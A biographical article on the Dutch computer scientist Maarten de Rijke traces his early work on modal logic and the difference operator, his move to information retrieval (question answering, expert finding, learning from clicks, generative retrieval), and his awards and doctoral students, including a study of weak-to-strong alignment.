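# Maarten de Rijke: from mathematical logic to information retrieval and the direction of ICAI

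## How did Maarten de Rijke become a logician?

Maarten de Rijke (born 1961) is a Dutch computer scientist and a Distinguished University Professor at the University of Amsterdam. He works on artificial intelligence and information retrieval, the study of search engines and other systems that connect people to information. He directs ICAI, a national network of public-private AI laboratories, and is a member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). His university biography also credits him with many grants from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the country's main public research funder. He originally trained as a philosopher and mathematician, and worked on modal logic for about ten years.

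### Two degrees and a doctorate

De Rijke comes from Vlissingen, a port in the southwest of the Netherlands. In the University of Amsterdam interview *Maarten de Rijke*, he recalls being an unmotivated secondary school student who did just enough. He worked and travelled for three years (his first job was stacking shelves) before enrolling in philosophy. He chose the subject because he was interested in how language can pass on knowledge and reflect something of the world.

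That interest led him to mathematics. He told the interviewer that studying the relationships between language and the world, or between one language and another, required "a fair amount of mathematical knowledge", and that the easiest way to acquire it was to take the degree. A second degree cost little at the time. He finished his master's in philosophy in 1989 and in mathematics in 1990, both cum laude.

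This is a recollection from decades later, but his early work supports it. He based his first major paper, *The Modal Logic of Inequality* (1992), on his master's thesis for the philosophy department, and it consists almost entirely of theorems and proofs. His thesis supervisor was Johan van Benthem, an Amsterdam logician best known for identifying exactly which part of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists") is equivalent to modal logic.

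Van Benthem was also the promotor of the doctorate, the professor formally responsible for it. Another Amsterdam logician, Dick de Jongh, supervised the work for the first six months. In De Rijke's metaphor, De Jongh taught him to fly and Van Benthem showed him "exotic destinations". A philosophy foundation subsidised by NWO paid for the research. De Rijke defended the thesis, *Extending Modal Logic*, on 3 December 1993. The university's biography lists the doctorate under theoretical computer science, which gives him degrees in three disciplines, although his first and last theses share much of their content.

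Dutch doctoral candidates traditionally add a sheet of short propositions to the thesis, and De Rijke included thirteen. Several are technical results on interpretability logic, a branch of modal logic that studies when one arithmetical theory can reproduce another. In others, he wrote that it was a great time to be doing modal logic and recommended carrying results and techniques from one discipline to another, which he considered more rewarding than finding out that you have reinvented the wheel. The twelfth is "Tough guys drive black BMW's," with a reference to a Charles Bukowski novel.

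### Points, arrows and "possibly"

Modal logic adds operators such as "possibly" and "necessarily" to ordinary propositional logic. The modern version starts from a set of points and a relation between them, often drawn as dots and arrows. The points can stand for possible worlds, for moments in time, with arrows from earlier to later, or for states of a computer program, with an arrow for each step the program can take. One point "sees" another when an arrow runs from the first to the second.

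A basic statement p is true at some points and false at others. "Possibly p", written ◊p, is true at a point if it sees at least one point where p is true. "Necessarily p", written □p, is true at a point if p is true at every point it sees. *Modal Logic*, the textbook De Rijke later wrote with Blackburn and Venema, compares a modal formula to a little automaton that stands at one point and can explore the rest only by moving to neighbouring ones.

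Logicians call the bare dots and arrows a frame. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every point, whichever points p is true at. Validity therefore depends only on the arrows, so a formula can describe their pattern. An example is p → ◊p, "if p, then possibly p". If every point sees itself, the formula is valid, because any point where p is true sees at least one such point, itself. If some point does not see itself, the formula fails there when p is true at that point and nowhere else. So p → ◊p is valid on exactly those frames in which every point sees itself.

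Many equally simple patterns have no such formula. De Rijke gives two reasons for extending modal logic, and the first is this kind of weakness, where the language cannot capture what matters about the structures being studied. The second is that researchers keep taking up new kinds of structure, which require new vocabulary. By 1993 the demand for it came from artificial intelligence, linguistics and theoretical computer science. He wrote that notions like "possible world" and "transworld identity" had given modal logic a "metaphysical" flavour that obscured its real use. Although he had studied philosophy, he saw a modal language as a restricted language for describing relational structures.

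### The difference operator

The thesis's main example of an extension is a single extra operator, D. The formula Dp is true at a point if p is true at some other point, whether or not an arrow leads there. De Rijke traces D to a 1976 paper by Krister Segerberg and lists three later groups who independently reinvented it, some while looking for ways to verify computer programs. He supplied much of the systematic theory, showing what one can and still can't express with D and which axioms govern it.

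His first example is the formula ◊p → Dp, which reads "if possibly p, then p somewhere else". It is valid on exactly those frames in which no point is accessible from itself.

Suppose first that no point sees itself, and that ◊p is true at a point w. Then w sees some point v where p is true. Since w does not see itself, v is a different point, so Dp is true at w. Now suppose that some point w does see itself, and let p be true only at w. Then ◊p is true at w because w sees itself, but Dp is false there because p is true at no other point, so the formula fails at w.

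Basic modal logic, with only ◊ and □, has no formula that does this. De Rijke leaves the check to the reader, but two small frames are enough for it. The first has two points, a and b, with an arrow from each to the other but none from either to itself. The second has one point, c, with an arrow to itself. Consider the map that sends both a and b to c. It sends every arrow in the first frame to the arrow from c to itself, and that arrow has a counterpart starting from a and another starting from b. A map with these two properties is a p-morphism, and when it covers the whole target frame, it preserves the validity of basic modal formulas.

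Any basic formula that is valid on the two-point frame is also valid on the one-point frame. Given any truth values at c, we can copy them to a and b, and every basic formula then has the same value at all three points. This holds for p because we copied its value, and for ◊p because a sees only b, b sees only a, and c sees only c. Longer formulas follow in the same way, one operator at a time. A formula that is valid on the two-point frame is true at a, so it is also true at c, and since the values at c were arbitrary, it is valid on the one-point frame. But a formula expressing "no point sees itself" would have to be valid on the two-point frame and not on the one-point frame, so no basic formula can express it.

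The argument doesn't apply to D because D is sensitive to the number of points. If p is true at both a and b, then Dp is true at a because p is true at another point, b. Dp is false at c because c is the only point in its model.

The same sensitivity lets D distinguish the integers from the natural numbers, because one can now say that every point has a predecessor. D can also fix the size of any finite frame, and if two finite frames validate the same formulas in ◊ and D, they are the same frame up to relabelling of the points. Even with D, however, one cannot express "some point sees itself", although "no point sees itself" is expressible, as above.

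### Names for points, and an error

D was harder to axiomatize than it looked. Ron Koymans had already given a short list of axioms from which one can derive every formula in D that is valid on all frames. De Rijke showed that adding even a simple principle can make the list incomplete. His example was the principle that whatever is true at a point is also true at some other point. No frame satisfies this, since one can always make a proposition true at only one point. A complete system would therefore be contradictory, but no contradiction follows from the enlarged list.

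His repair was a new rule of proof, which followed suggestions from Yde Venema and Valentin Goranko and an older idea of Dov Gabbay's. The formula p ∧ ¬Dp means that p is true here and nowhere else, so p can serve as a name for the current point. If one can prove a conclusion by assuming that the current point has a name, and the name doesn't occur in the conclusion, the rule lets one drop the assumption. In the problem case, the added principle yields p → Dp, which contradicts p ∧ ¬Dp. Naming the point therefore leads to a contradiction, which the rule lets one derive without the assumption, as it should. De Rijke proved that with this rule, one can add any finite number of axioms in D alone and still derive everything valid on the corresponding frames.

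An early version of the paper contained a similar theorem for ◊ and D together, covering the Sahlqvist formulas, a large class that one can recognise by their shape and that always describe first-order patterns of arrows. Venema found a mistake in the proof, which De Rijke acknowledged in print as serious. De Rijke published a weaker version, and Venema went on to prove the full theorem for a language with both forward-looking and backward-looking operators. Venema's own thesis, *Many-Dimensional Modal Logic*, has a section on the D-operator in a chapter called "Rules for the Undefinable". The theorem later went into the textbook, whose final chapter, *Extended Modal Logic*, ranks it among the most general completeness results known in modal logic. Its authors are not neutral judges of this, but the theorem does cover a whole class of axioms at once.

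That chapter also compares D to a "heavy cast-iron hammer", unsuited to delicate jobs. One measure of this heaviness is how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true anywhere. For basic modal logic, this takes an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length. In 1992 De Rijke did not know whether that was still so once D was added to ◊. According to the textbook, adding D makes the problem complete for exponential time, so the running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Logicians have kept using D despite this. *Derivational Modal Logics with the Difference Modality*, for instance, gives complete axioms for a language with D that describes topological spaces, including Euclidean space of two or more dimensions.

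De Rijke also used D elsewhere in the thesis to find complete axioms for a dynamic modal logic that Van Benthem had designed, and for Peirce algebras, which combine reasoning about sets with reasoning about relations. The remaining chapters are more general. One proves versions of a series of theorems about first-order logic for a broad class of modal languages. Another gives procedures that, in many important cases, find the first-order condition that a modal formula places on the arrows, as was done by hand in the two examples above.

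### CWI, Warwick and the textbook

After his doctorate, De Rijke became a postdoc at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and then a Warwick Research Fellow at the University of Warwick in England. He returned to the University of Amsterdam in 1998. He continued to work in logic throughout this period. The textbook's *Bibliography* lists his 1995 CWI report on modal model theory, and in 1998 he published a reworked version of his thesis chapter on Van Benthem's dynamic logic. De Rijke (1998) begins by remarking that many logical systems now deal with the structure and processing of information. He argues that actual inference mixes short-term changes with long-term static effects, so a logic of inference should have room for both.

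In 2001 Cambridge University Press published *Modal Logic*, which De Rijke wrote with Venema and Patrick Blackburn, a logician De Rijke had worked with during his own doctorate. They dedicated it "For Johan", presumably Van Benthem. They organised the book around three slogans: modal languages are simple but expressive ways of talking about relational structures, they describe those structures from the inside, and they are not isolated formal systems. De Rijke had argued for the first of these in his thesis.

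The seven chapters cover basic definitions, models, frames, completeness, algebra, computational complexity and, finally, extended languages. Beginners can follow a marked basic track, but they need to know some first-order logic first. The book leaves out modal logic with quantifiers and most of proof theory. It also omits interpretability logic, on which De Rijke had published in the early 1990s, because introductions to that field are typically "about ten percent modal and ninety percent arithmetical".

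More than 1,500 publications have cited the book. The reviewer for the journal *Studia Logica* recommended it as a graduate textbook and as a reference for experienced researchers, and added that much of it can be read just for fun.

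## Why did he move to information retrieval, and what has he contributed?

In the University of Amsterdam interview, De Rijke explained the move by saying that at some point one wants "to do something with the theories that you develop". He named his specialism as question answering, meaning systems that return an answer rather than a search engine's list of documents. He gave no date for the move, but papers and job notices suggest it happened between about 1998 and 2004, and it seems to have been gradual.

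In 1998 he was still publishing on modal logic, but he had also begun to look at the web. In *Describing and Querying Semistructured Data*, Alechina and De Rijke (1998) studied a logician's question: what can one express about data that has some regularities but no fixed format? Much of the online material that search engines work with is data of this kind.

Four years later, he was hiring a different kind of researcher. De Rijke (2002), in *13.546, Jobs*, advertised a postdoc position in his Language and Inference Technology group, which had nearly 25 members. NWO and the university funded the position through "Computing with Meaning", an NWO Pionier project that aimed to identify meaningful information in ordinary text. Candidates needed experience with machine learning or statistical modelling and had to want to build and evaluate systems. The notice didn't list logic as a requirement,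 although the group's interests still ranged from automated reasoning and formal verification to question answering.

De Rijke's institutional move came last. In *Hoezo?* (roughly "How so?"), a short Dutch essay, De Rijke (2016) dates his switch to the university's Informatics Institute to April 2004. He became a full professor that month. His entry in the university's register of professors, *prof. dr. M. de Rijke, 1961* (Album Academicum), lists the chair as "Informatieverwerking en internet" (information processing and the internet). He delivered his inaugural lecture, *Levens zoekbaar* ("Lives, searchable"), in October 2006.

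### Why matching words is not enough

De Rijke told the interviewer that a standard search engine mostly looks for documents that share words with the query. This works acceptably when someone wants to read about a subject, but badly when they want an answer to a question, because the query doesn't contain the answer.

One of the example questions in *Hoezo?* is "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" A page can contain every word of that question without answering it, as in "Visitors often ask how tall the Eiffel Tower is." The sentence "Gustave Eiffel's landmark rises 330 metres above the Champ de Mars" does answer it, though it shares only "Eiffel" and "the" with the question. A question answering system therefore has to work out that "how tall" calls for a length, find passages that contain one, and check that the length belongs to the right object. De Rijke recalled that finding enough documents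 to draw answers from was itself a problem and took him quite a while.

Question answering was harder still in Dutch, for which few language tools existed. *Building infrastructure for Dutch question answering* (2003) presented the first system to answer Dutch questions on any subject. His group tested it on the Dutch questions from CLEF, a European evaluation campaign for multilingual search, and listed the language resources needed for further progress.

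### How far logic carried over

De Rijke continued to use logic for several years after he moved to information retrieval. In *Postdoc Position in Question Answering*, De Rijke (2003) advertised a position on a three-year project on questions about time, with inference in the "central role". A reader may learn from a text that one event happened before a second and that the second happened during a third, and have to work out the rest. The plan was for a program to do this by automated reasoning, at every stage from analysing the question to generating the answer. Moments ordered from earlier to later are also a textbook example of the structures that modal logic describes.

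His earlier work in logic carries over most clearly into his group's work on XML, a format that marks up the nested parts of a document, such as chapters, titles and paragraphs. An XML document is a tree in which each part is a point, with arrows to the parts directly inside it. XPath is the standard language for picking out parts of such a tree. The XPath expression chapter[title] selects chapters that have a title directly inside them, so the condition in brackets is the modal formula ◊title, which means "an arrow leads from this point to a title".

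*Semantic Characterizations of Navigational XPath* (2005) makes the correspondence exact. The core of XPath, used to select parts of a document, can express exactly what first-order logic can express with two variables. Four simple connectives are enough to define the paths it can describe from one part to another, and these paths are exactly the first-order relations that are "safe for bisimulation". A bisimulation links the points of two structures so that linked points agree on all basic statements and every step from one has a matching step from the other. (The map from two points to one in the discussion of the difference operator is an example, once the truth values have been copied across.) A relation is safe if every bisimulation also matches steps along that relation. The notion of safety comes from Van Benthem, so this result about a tool for web developers belongs to De Rijke's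 old field.

A related paper, *A modal perspective on path constraints* (2003), deals with rules such as "everyone you can reach as the author of a book can also be reached through the library's list of people". It uses modal logic and automata theory to show that a program can reason about several classes of such rules, and how much computation this takes. Some of the decidability results were already known, but the paper contributed better complexity bounds and an explanation of why the known results hold.

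Kamps, Marx and colleagues combined logic and experiment in *Articulating Information Needs in XML Query Languages* (2006) to study whether a more expressive query language helps people say what they are looking for. They modelled what a user might know about a collection's structure and defined query languages to fit. They also compared retrieval with and without structure on the test suite of INEX, an evaluation initiative for XML search. About two-thirds of the queries needed nothing more elaborate than the separate author and title fields of a library catalogue, and people used structure as a hint about where to look rather than a strict requirement. A purely logical approach, in which a document either satisfies a condition or doesn't, handles such hints poorly. Ranking by probability handles them much better, and most of De Rijke's later work uses it.

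### Finding experts

Expert finding means ranking the people in an organisation by how likely they are to know about a topic, using only the organisation's documents. Balog, Azzopardi and De Rijke presented two probabilistic models for this task in *Formal models for expert finding in enterprise corpora* (2006).

One can rank people by p(person | query), the probability that someone is an expert given the query. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(query | person) × p(person) / p(query). The denominator, p(query), is the same for everybody. If everyone is equally likely to be an expert before the query is known, p(person) is also the same for everybody, and ranking people by p(query | person) alone gives the same order.

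Both models calculate this number from the probability of the query's words in each document and a weight, p(document | person), for how strongly the document is tied to the person. They differ in the order of the steps.

The candidate-based model merges a person's documents into a single profile by taking a weighted average of each word's probability across the documents. It then multiplies the profile's probabilities for all the words in the query.

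The document-based model scores each document against the whole query first, and only then adds up over documents:

p(query | person) = sum over documents of p(query | document) × p(document | person)

Suppose a query has probability 0.02 under one document and 0.001 under another. A person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two documents scores 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0181. A person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.004 + 0.0008 = 0.0048. The first person ranks higher because most of their weight is on the document that fits the query better.

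The order of the steps matters for queries of more than one word. Say the query is "solar loans". Anna has written one report on solar panels and another on loans. Bram has written one report on solar loans and another on something unrelated. Let each query word have probability 0.1 in any report that contains it and 0 elsewhere, and give each report a weight of one half. In the candidate-based model, both people have a profile with 0.05 for "solar" and 0.05 for "loans", so both score 0.0025 and the model can't tell them apart. In the document-based model, Anna scores 0, because neither of her reports contains both words, and Bram scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. (Real systems give missing words a small probability, so Anna would score slightly above zero.)

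Balog and colleagues compared the models on the enterprise collections of TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. The document-based model consistently performed best. The example above suggests one reason, though it's a constructed case. The model also has the practical advantage that it can be added to an existing document search engine. Balog and colleagues rate its performance as excellent compared with other methods that need no training examples.

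In the 2005 collection, taken from the World Wide Web Consortium's website, the "experts" on a topic were the members of the relevant working group, but membership is only a rough proxy for knowledge. The results depend heavily on the weights. Balog and colleagues call reliable associations between people and documents crucial to performance, and a document may give someone's full name, only a surname or only an e-mail address.

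*A language modeling framework for expert finding* (2009) developed the models into a general framework. By 2012 there was enough research for a 130-page survey, *Expertise Retrieval* (Balog, Fang and colleagues, 2012), which De Rijke co-wrote.

### Learning from clicks

Much of his group's later work is on learning to rank, which means training a system to put results in a good order. Clicks are easy to collect as training data, but they are misleading because people look at the top of the page first, so a mediocre result there can get more clicks than a good one further down.

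The usual correction is to weight each click by how rarely people examine its position. If one user in four examines a position, a click there counts four times. Suppose a search engine shows the same page 1,000 times. Everyone examines the top result and 20% click it, so it gets 200 clicks. Only 250 people examine the fifth result, but 40% of them click it, so it gets 100. The worse result therefore gets twice as many raw clicks. After weighting, the fifth result has 400 clicks and the top one still has 200, as we would expect if everyone had examined both.

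This method, inverse propensity scoring, has well-known weaknesses. If one user in a hundred examines a position, a stray click there counts a hundred times, which makes the estimates noisy. A result that the system never shows gets no clicks, so weighting clicks cannot correct for its absence.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, a 2020 University of Amsterdam paper by Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and De Rijke, addresses a third weakness. Users trust search engines, so they sometimes click on a top result just because it is at the top. Suppose that users click on a relevant result in first place 90% of the time and on an irrelevant one 30% of the time. If each is shown there 1,000 times, the irrelevant result gets 300 clicks when it should get none. The only weight that would reduce those 300 clicks to 0 is 0 itself, which would also remove the relevant result's 900 clicks.

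The paper's correction subtracts the clicks that trust alone would produce, here 300, and then divides by the difference that relevance makes to the probability of a click, here 0.6. The irrelevant result gets (300 − 300) / 0.6 = 0 and the relevant one (900 − 300) / 0.6 = 1,000, as they should. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that this correction removes the bias and that weighting clicks cannot do so in general. Without trust bias, the correction reduces to the older method.

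They tested it on search data with known relevance labels and simulated clicks, and its rankings were closer to the best possible ones than the older method's. Simulation made it possible to check the rankings against the true relevance of the results, which real click logs don't record. But the simulated users behave as the theory assumes, and applying the method to real users requires estimating the 90% and the 30% first.

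A year later Oosterhuis and De Rijke won the best paper award at WSDM, a leading conference on web search, for a method that works both on old click logs and on clicks that arrive while the system is learning. The group still works on this subject, and in July Hager, Zoeter and De Rijke (2026) published *CLAX*, a software library for models of click behaviour.

### Generative retrieval and UNITE

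A conventional search engine looks up queries in an index, a table of which words or meanings occur in which documents. In generative retrieval, a trained model takes the query and produces a document's identifier, or the answer itself, piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. The model's parameters in effect store the collection. This removes the need for a separate index, but makes it harder to add a document, trace where a result came from, or rule out fluent but wrong answers.

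In June 2025 the European Research Council awarded De Rijke an Advanced Grant of €2.5 million for UNITE, a project on making such systems robust. According to the University of Amsterdam announcement, the goal is generative retrieval with "verifiable guarantees" of three kinds. Accuracy means providing precise information and explaining the context in which it can be used. Reliability means performing consistently and fairly across sensitive attributes such as gender. Resilience means withstanding unexpected changes in the data and deliberate manipulation.

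His earlier work offers a precedent for "verifiable guarantees", a strong phrase for this kind of technology. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu et al., 2022) addresses attacks that raise a page's ranking by replacing some of its words with synonyms. It defines a ranking as certified for, say, the top ten if no permitted set of substitutions can lift a page from outside the top ten into it, and gives a method for obtaining such certificates. The guarantee covers only one type of attack, and only systems that rank existing documents. UNITE has to find comparable guarantees for models that generate their output.

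Even without an attacker, such models can miss the right document. They typically build an identifier one symbol at a time and keep only the few most probable beginnings at each step. Suppose the possible first symbols are A, B and C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the model keeps two of them, dropping C. If the right document is C7, and 7 follows C with probability 0.9, the full identifier has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If the best continuations of A and B have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, their full identifiers reach only 0.12 and 0.14, so the model has dropped the most probable identifier after one symbol.

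In a NeurIPS paper, Chen, De Rijke and colleagues (2026) study how to retain these beginnings in collections that combine media such as text and images. The paper, *Closing the Indexing-Decoding Gap in Multimodal Generative Retrieval via Prefix Retention Optimization*, is most relevant to UNITE's first aim, because a model that discards the right document early can't be accurate, however well it has learned the collection.

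He has since returned to research on reasoning. In 2026 he co-wrote *OrLog*, which combines language models with probabilistic reasoning to resolve complex queries, and co-presented tutorials on reasoning for information retrieval at two conferences. This work is very different from modal logic, but its aim is similar to that of the 2003 project on questions about time.

### What his peers have honoured

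According to his University of Amsterdam biography, de Rijke has published more than 1,200 papers and has an h-index of 100, meaning at least 100 of them have at least 100 citations each. He has averaged over thirty papers a year since his first degrees. Nearly all the recent ones have co-authors, so the totals measure the output of a large group as well as his own. The reasons award panels gave are a better guide to what other researchers value in the work.

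The KNAW announced his election on 16 May 2017 (LNVH, the Dutch Network of Women Professors, *KNAW selects 26 new members*). Amsterdam Data Science's *Frank van Harmelen & Maarten de Rijke Appointed KNAW Members* describes him as best known for "the science behind search engines" and as one of the first to build search engines for social media. According to the same article, the Academy had never before elected two computer scientists in one year.

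Also in 2017 he received the Tony Kent Strix Award, a British prize for information retrieval. Information Today's *UKeiG announces 2017 Tony Kent Strix Award winner* cites his "major and sustained contributions" and mentions semantic search, retrieval from semi-structured data such as XML, and the analysis of sentiment and credibility online. In 2022 he joined the SIGIR Academy, the honorary body of the field's main professional association. *SIGIR Academy class of 2022*, published by his own research group, IRLab, quotes only the general criterion that members are "the principal leaders in IR".

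The award most relevant to his change of field is the Keith van Rijsbergen Award, which he was the first to receive, in 2024 (IRLab, 2024). It is for researchers who use theory to develop new models or concepts in information retrieval. The panel singled out his efforts to ensure "strong theoretical foundations" across his work (University of Amsterdam, 2024). At the conference where he received the award, he also gave a keynote on transparency. He had raised that theme eight years earlier in *Hoezo?*, where he wrote that search researchers were working hard on machines that can explain how they reached their results.

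The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society, named him a Fellow in its class of 2024. The University of Amsterdam announcement cites his contributions to information retrieval and his "leadership in public-private research collaborations". His University of Amsterdam awards list dates his KNAW membership from 2018, a year after the Academy announced it.

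## Who are his main students and collaborators?

De Rijke's University of Amsterdam biography calls him "the proud supervisor of over 100 PhD students". The numbered list on his university page, *PhD students*, had 87 entries in August 2026 and 89 by early November, of which 84 were completed doctorates and five had a planned date. The page lists current students separately, so the figure of over 100 probably includes them.

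De Rijke was promotor for 74 of the 84 completed doctorates and co-promotor for the other ten. Every Dutch doctoral candidate needs a promotor, as Van Benthem was for De Rijke. De Rijke's first students took their doctorates at ILLC, Amsterdam's institute for logic. According to its *Code of Practice*, all full professors may act as promotor, and some associate professors receive the right. De Rijke was co-promotor of the first four doctorates, from 2000 to 2003. He became a full professor in 2004 and was promotor for the first time in 2005.

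The University of Amsterdam requires at least two supervisors for a PhD, according to its economics and business faculty (UvA EB). De Rijke is the only supervisor listed for eight theses, the last from 2014. Since then, the second supervisor has often been one of his former students, eleven of whom have co-supervised later theses on the list. Harrie Oosterhuis, who graduated in 2020, helped supervise Jin Huang, and Huang helped supervise Yuyue Zhao, a 2025 graduate.

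### From hybrid logic to language models

The first three theses are about logic. Carlos Areces (2000), whose promotor was Van Benthem, worked on description and hybrid logics. Hybrid logic adds names for individual points to modal logic, something De Rijke had done indirectly with the difference operator. Rosella Gennari (2002) and Juan Heguiabehere (2003) worked on automated reasoning and computational modal logic. *From Document Retrieval to Question Answering*, the title of Christof Monz's thesis, the fourth, could describe the whole group at that time. Monz defended it in December 2003, the same month as Heguiabehere.

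Between 2005 and 2009 de Rijke's students worked on parsing, XML, blogs and finding experts. Some work on logic continued as late as 2016, when Evgeny Sherkhonov wrote a thesis on query containment, the question of whether every answer to one query must also be an answer to another.

Semantic search, which works with concepts, people and organisations as well as words, became a regular subject from 2010. Learning from clicks followed in 2013 with Katja Hofmann's thesis on search engines that learn while people use them. Work on clicks has continued for longer than work on most of the group's subjects. A recent example is Philipp Hager's thesis on click models, from April 2026. Recommender systems became prominent later, and seven of the 22 theses from 2023 to 2025 deal with them.

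As a sideline, De Rijke and his former student Monz jointly supervised six theses on machine translation between 2012 and 2020. For the last two, Monz took over the senior role of promotor and De Rijke was co-promotor.

Much of the work now involves large language models. In 2025 Zhao wrote about using them in recommender systems, Chuan Meng wrote about "agentic workflows", in which a system searches in several steps, and Yougang Lyu wrote about making language models behave as people intend.

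### Where the graduates went

According to the University of Amsterdam list, of the 37 people who completed doctorates from 2020 to 2025, 24 are at companies, ten at universities and three at public research institutes. The companies include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as Dutch businesses such as the supermarket chain Albert Heijn and the online shop Bol.

These are not always first jobs. Dan Li and Ziming Li count as company hires, at Elsevier and Amazon, but both first worked as postdocs in Amsterdam, according to *People*, the staff page of the university's Information Retrieval Lab. Counting only first jobs would narrow the gap a little, but companies would still be well ahead.

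Krisztian Balog is the best known of de Rijke's students who stayed in academia. His thesis, *People Search in the Enterprise* (2008), grew out of the expert-finding models. He remained as a postdoc working on semantic search, moved to NTNU in Trondheim, Norway, and is now a full professor at the University of Stavanger. When he visited the Amsterdam lab in 2024, he was also affiliated with Google.

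Edgar Meij's thesis was *Combining Concepts and Language Models for Information Access* (2010). At the time, a "language model" in this field usually meant a table of word probabilities. After a postdoc on a European project, he went into industry, first at Yahoo Labs and then at Bloomberg in London. He later co-supervised two of De Rijke's students.

Wouter Weerkamp and Manos Tsagkias both wrote about social media, Weerkamp in *Finding People and their Utterances in Social Media* (2011) and Tsagkias in *Mining Social Media* (2012). According to the University of Amsterdam's list of former postdocs, both stayed on as postdocs and then left for their own startup, 904Labs. The PhD list instead has Weerkamp at TomTom and Tsagkias at Apple.

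Oosterhuis joined De Rijke's group as a master's student. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists 25 publications with De Rijke up to 2022, the first from 2015. In his thesis, *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), he tries to unify learning from old click logs with learning from live clicks. He then went to Radboud University in Nijmegen. In 2021 he won the best paper award at SIGIR, the field's main conference, for a paper he wrote alone, and in 2022 he worked at Twitter. According to IRLab, he returned to Amsterdam as an associate professor in May 2026.

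Ana Lucic and Maria Heuss worked on making systems easier to understand. Lucic's thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), covers algorithms, users and teaching. She then joined Microsoft Research in Amsterdam. Heuss wrote *Responsible Advice-Giving Systems* (2025) on fairness and interpretability in search. She became an assistant professor in the lab in January 2026, according to IRLab, and was supervising a PhD student by May.

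### Yougang Lyu and weak-to-strong alignment

Lyu defended his thesis, *Aligning Language Models with Human Understanding and Behavior* (Lyu, 2025), on 3 July 2025, with De Rijke as promotor and Zhaochun Ren of Leiden University as co-promotor. He uses "alignment" broadly. The first of four studies tries to stop models from relying on accidental cues, such as guessing that two sentences contradict each other because one contains "never". The second trains models to give more complete, factual and logical answers. The third concerns supervisors weaker than the model they train, and the fourth has a model look for cognitive biases in a prompt and rewrite it before making a decision. Lucic, by then back at the University of Amsterdam, and Monz sat on the committee. Lyu has since joined Huawei in Amsterdam.

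The third study is the closest to AI safety. Developers usually train a model's behaviour on people's judgements of which answers are better. If a model becomes more capable than the people judging it, those judgements become unreliable. Weak-to-strong alignment is the problem of getting such a model to behave as intended anyway.

Nobody can test this directly yet, so in *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used an analogy that OpenAI researchers had introduced a year earlier, in which small models stand in for the human supervisors and teach a much larger model. The teachers were three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the student was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

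For each dataset, Lyu and colleagues took 10,000 training examples and split them in half. They trained the teachers on good answers from the first half. They then had one teacher answer the questions in the second half and trained the student on its answers instead of the human ones. For each model, they also trained a "negative" counterpart to give bad answers, then kept it fixed.

After that, the models trained one another in rounds:

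1. All three teachers answer each question, and the student keeps the answer it finds least surprising. This assumes that an answer the student finds improbable is more likely to be a bad one.
2. The student's negative twin supplies a bad answer to the same question, and the student learns to prefer the teacher's answer.
3. The improved student writes new answers. Each teacher learns to prefer these to the answers of its own negative twin.

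Good examples thus come from another model, because models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to deteriorate. Bad examples come from a copy of the model being trained, since its own typical mistakes are the ones it most needs to unlearn.

The preference step uses an existing method, direct preference optimization. Let g be the factor by which the good answer's probability has changed relative to a reference copy of the model, and b the same factor for the bad answer. With the method's one scaling constant set to 1, the loss for the pair is

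−log( g / (g + b) )

At the start g and b are both 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. But it falls just as far if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio of g to b. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second term that directly rewards a higher probability for the good answer.

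They compared the result with six other methods on three test sets of helpful and harmless answers, scored by a separate reward model. Simply training the student on the teachers' answers gave an average score of 49.41. Two of the other methods also work in rounds. In self-rewarding, which came closest to MACPO, the student grades its own answers. In SPIN, the student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

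| Average score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 51.62 | 46.02 | not reported |
| Self-rewarding | 54.96 | 56.57 | 55.62 |
| MACPO | 59.47 | 67.35 | 67.85 |

Most of MACPO's lead comes from the second round. On the harmlessness test set, it scored 59.20 after one round, about level with the best rival's 59.29, and 69.55 after the second. Human judges also preferred MACPO's answers to those of self-rewarding, choosing them in 80% of comparisons on the helpfulness set, against 11% for self-rewarding. The gap was smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 56% against 16%.

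The comparison is good evidence that the method works for models supervising models. It is less clear how well it would work with human teachers, because the teachers in the method improve by learning from the student. When Lyu and colleagues froze the teachers, the student did worse. Human teachers would have to adjust their judgement to the system they are supposed to be judging, which could make their supervision less useful. The number of teachers also matters, since with only one, the student began to get worse after the second round.

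De Rijke is the sixth of the paper's seven authors, and Zhaochun Ren is the corresponding author. Lyu credits both of them with conceptualization, methodology, supervision, funding and writing, and himself with the software, the analysis and a share of the ideas and writing. In the acknowledgements, Lyu mentions weekly meetings with De Rijke and ends his thanks to him with "my captain". Acknowledgements rarely criticize a supervisor, but the weekly meetings suggest De Rijke was closely involved.

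### Lasting collaborations

De Rijke's closest institutional partner is Evangelos Kanoulas, who directs the Information Retrieval Lab, where De Rijke is one of the senior staff. The two have jointly supervised ten of the 84 completed doctorates. De Rijke was sole promotor for six of the ten, Kanoulas for three, and they shared the role for one. Two of the lab's seven senior staff, Oosterhuis and Heuss, are former students of De Rijke.

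Zhaochun Ren, another former student, wrote his 2016 thesis on monitoring social media, joined the Chinese online retailer JD.com and later moved to Leiden. He was co-promotor for Lyu and, in 2024, for Zihan Wang. According to IRLab, he and De Rijke have been supervising another student together since July 2026.

Pengjie Ren came to Amsterdam as a postdoc on conversational search and left for Shandong University in December 2020. In 2022 he was co-promotor of two Amsterdam theses on dialogue systems, one of them about detecting harmful replies. Both men co-wrote the MACPO paper and worked with De Rijke again on *Learning Robust Sequential Recommenders through Confident Soft Labels* (2025), about systems that predict what a user will want next.

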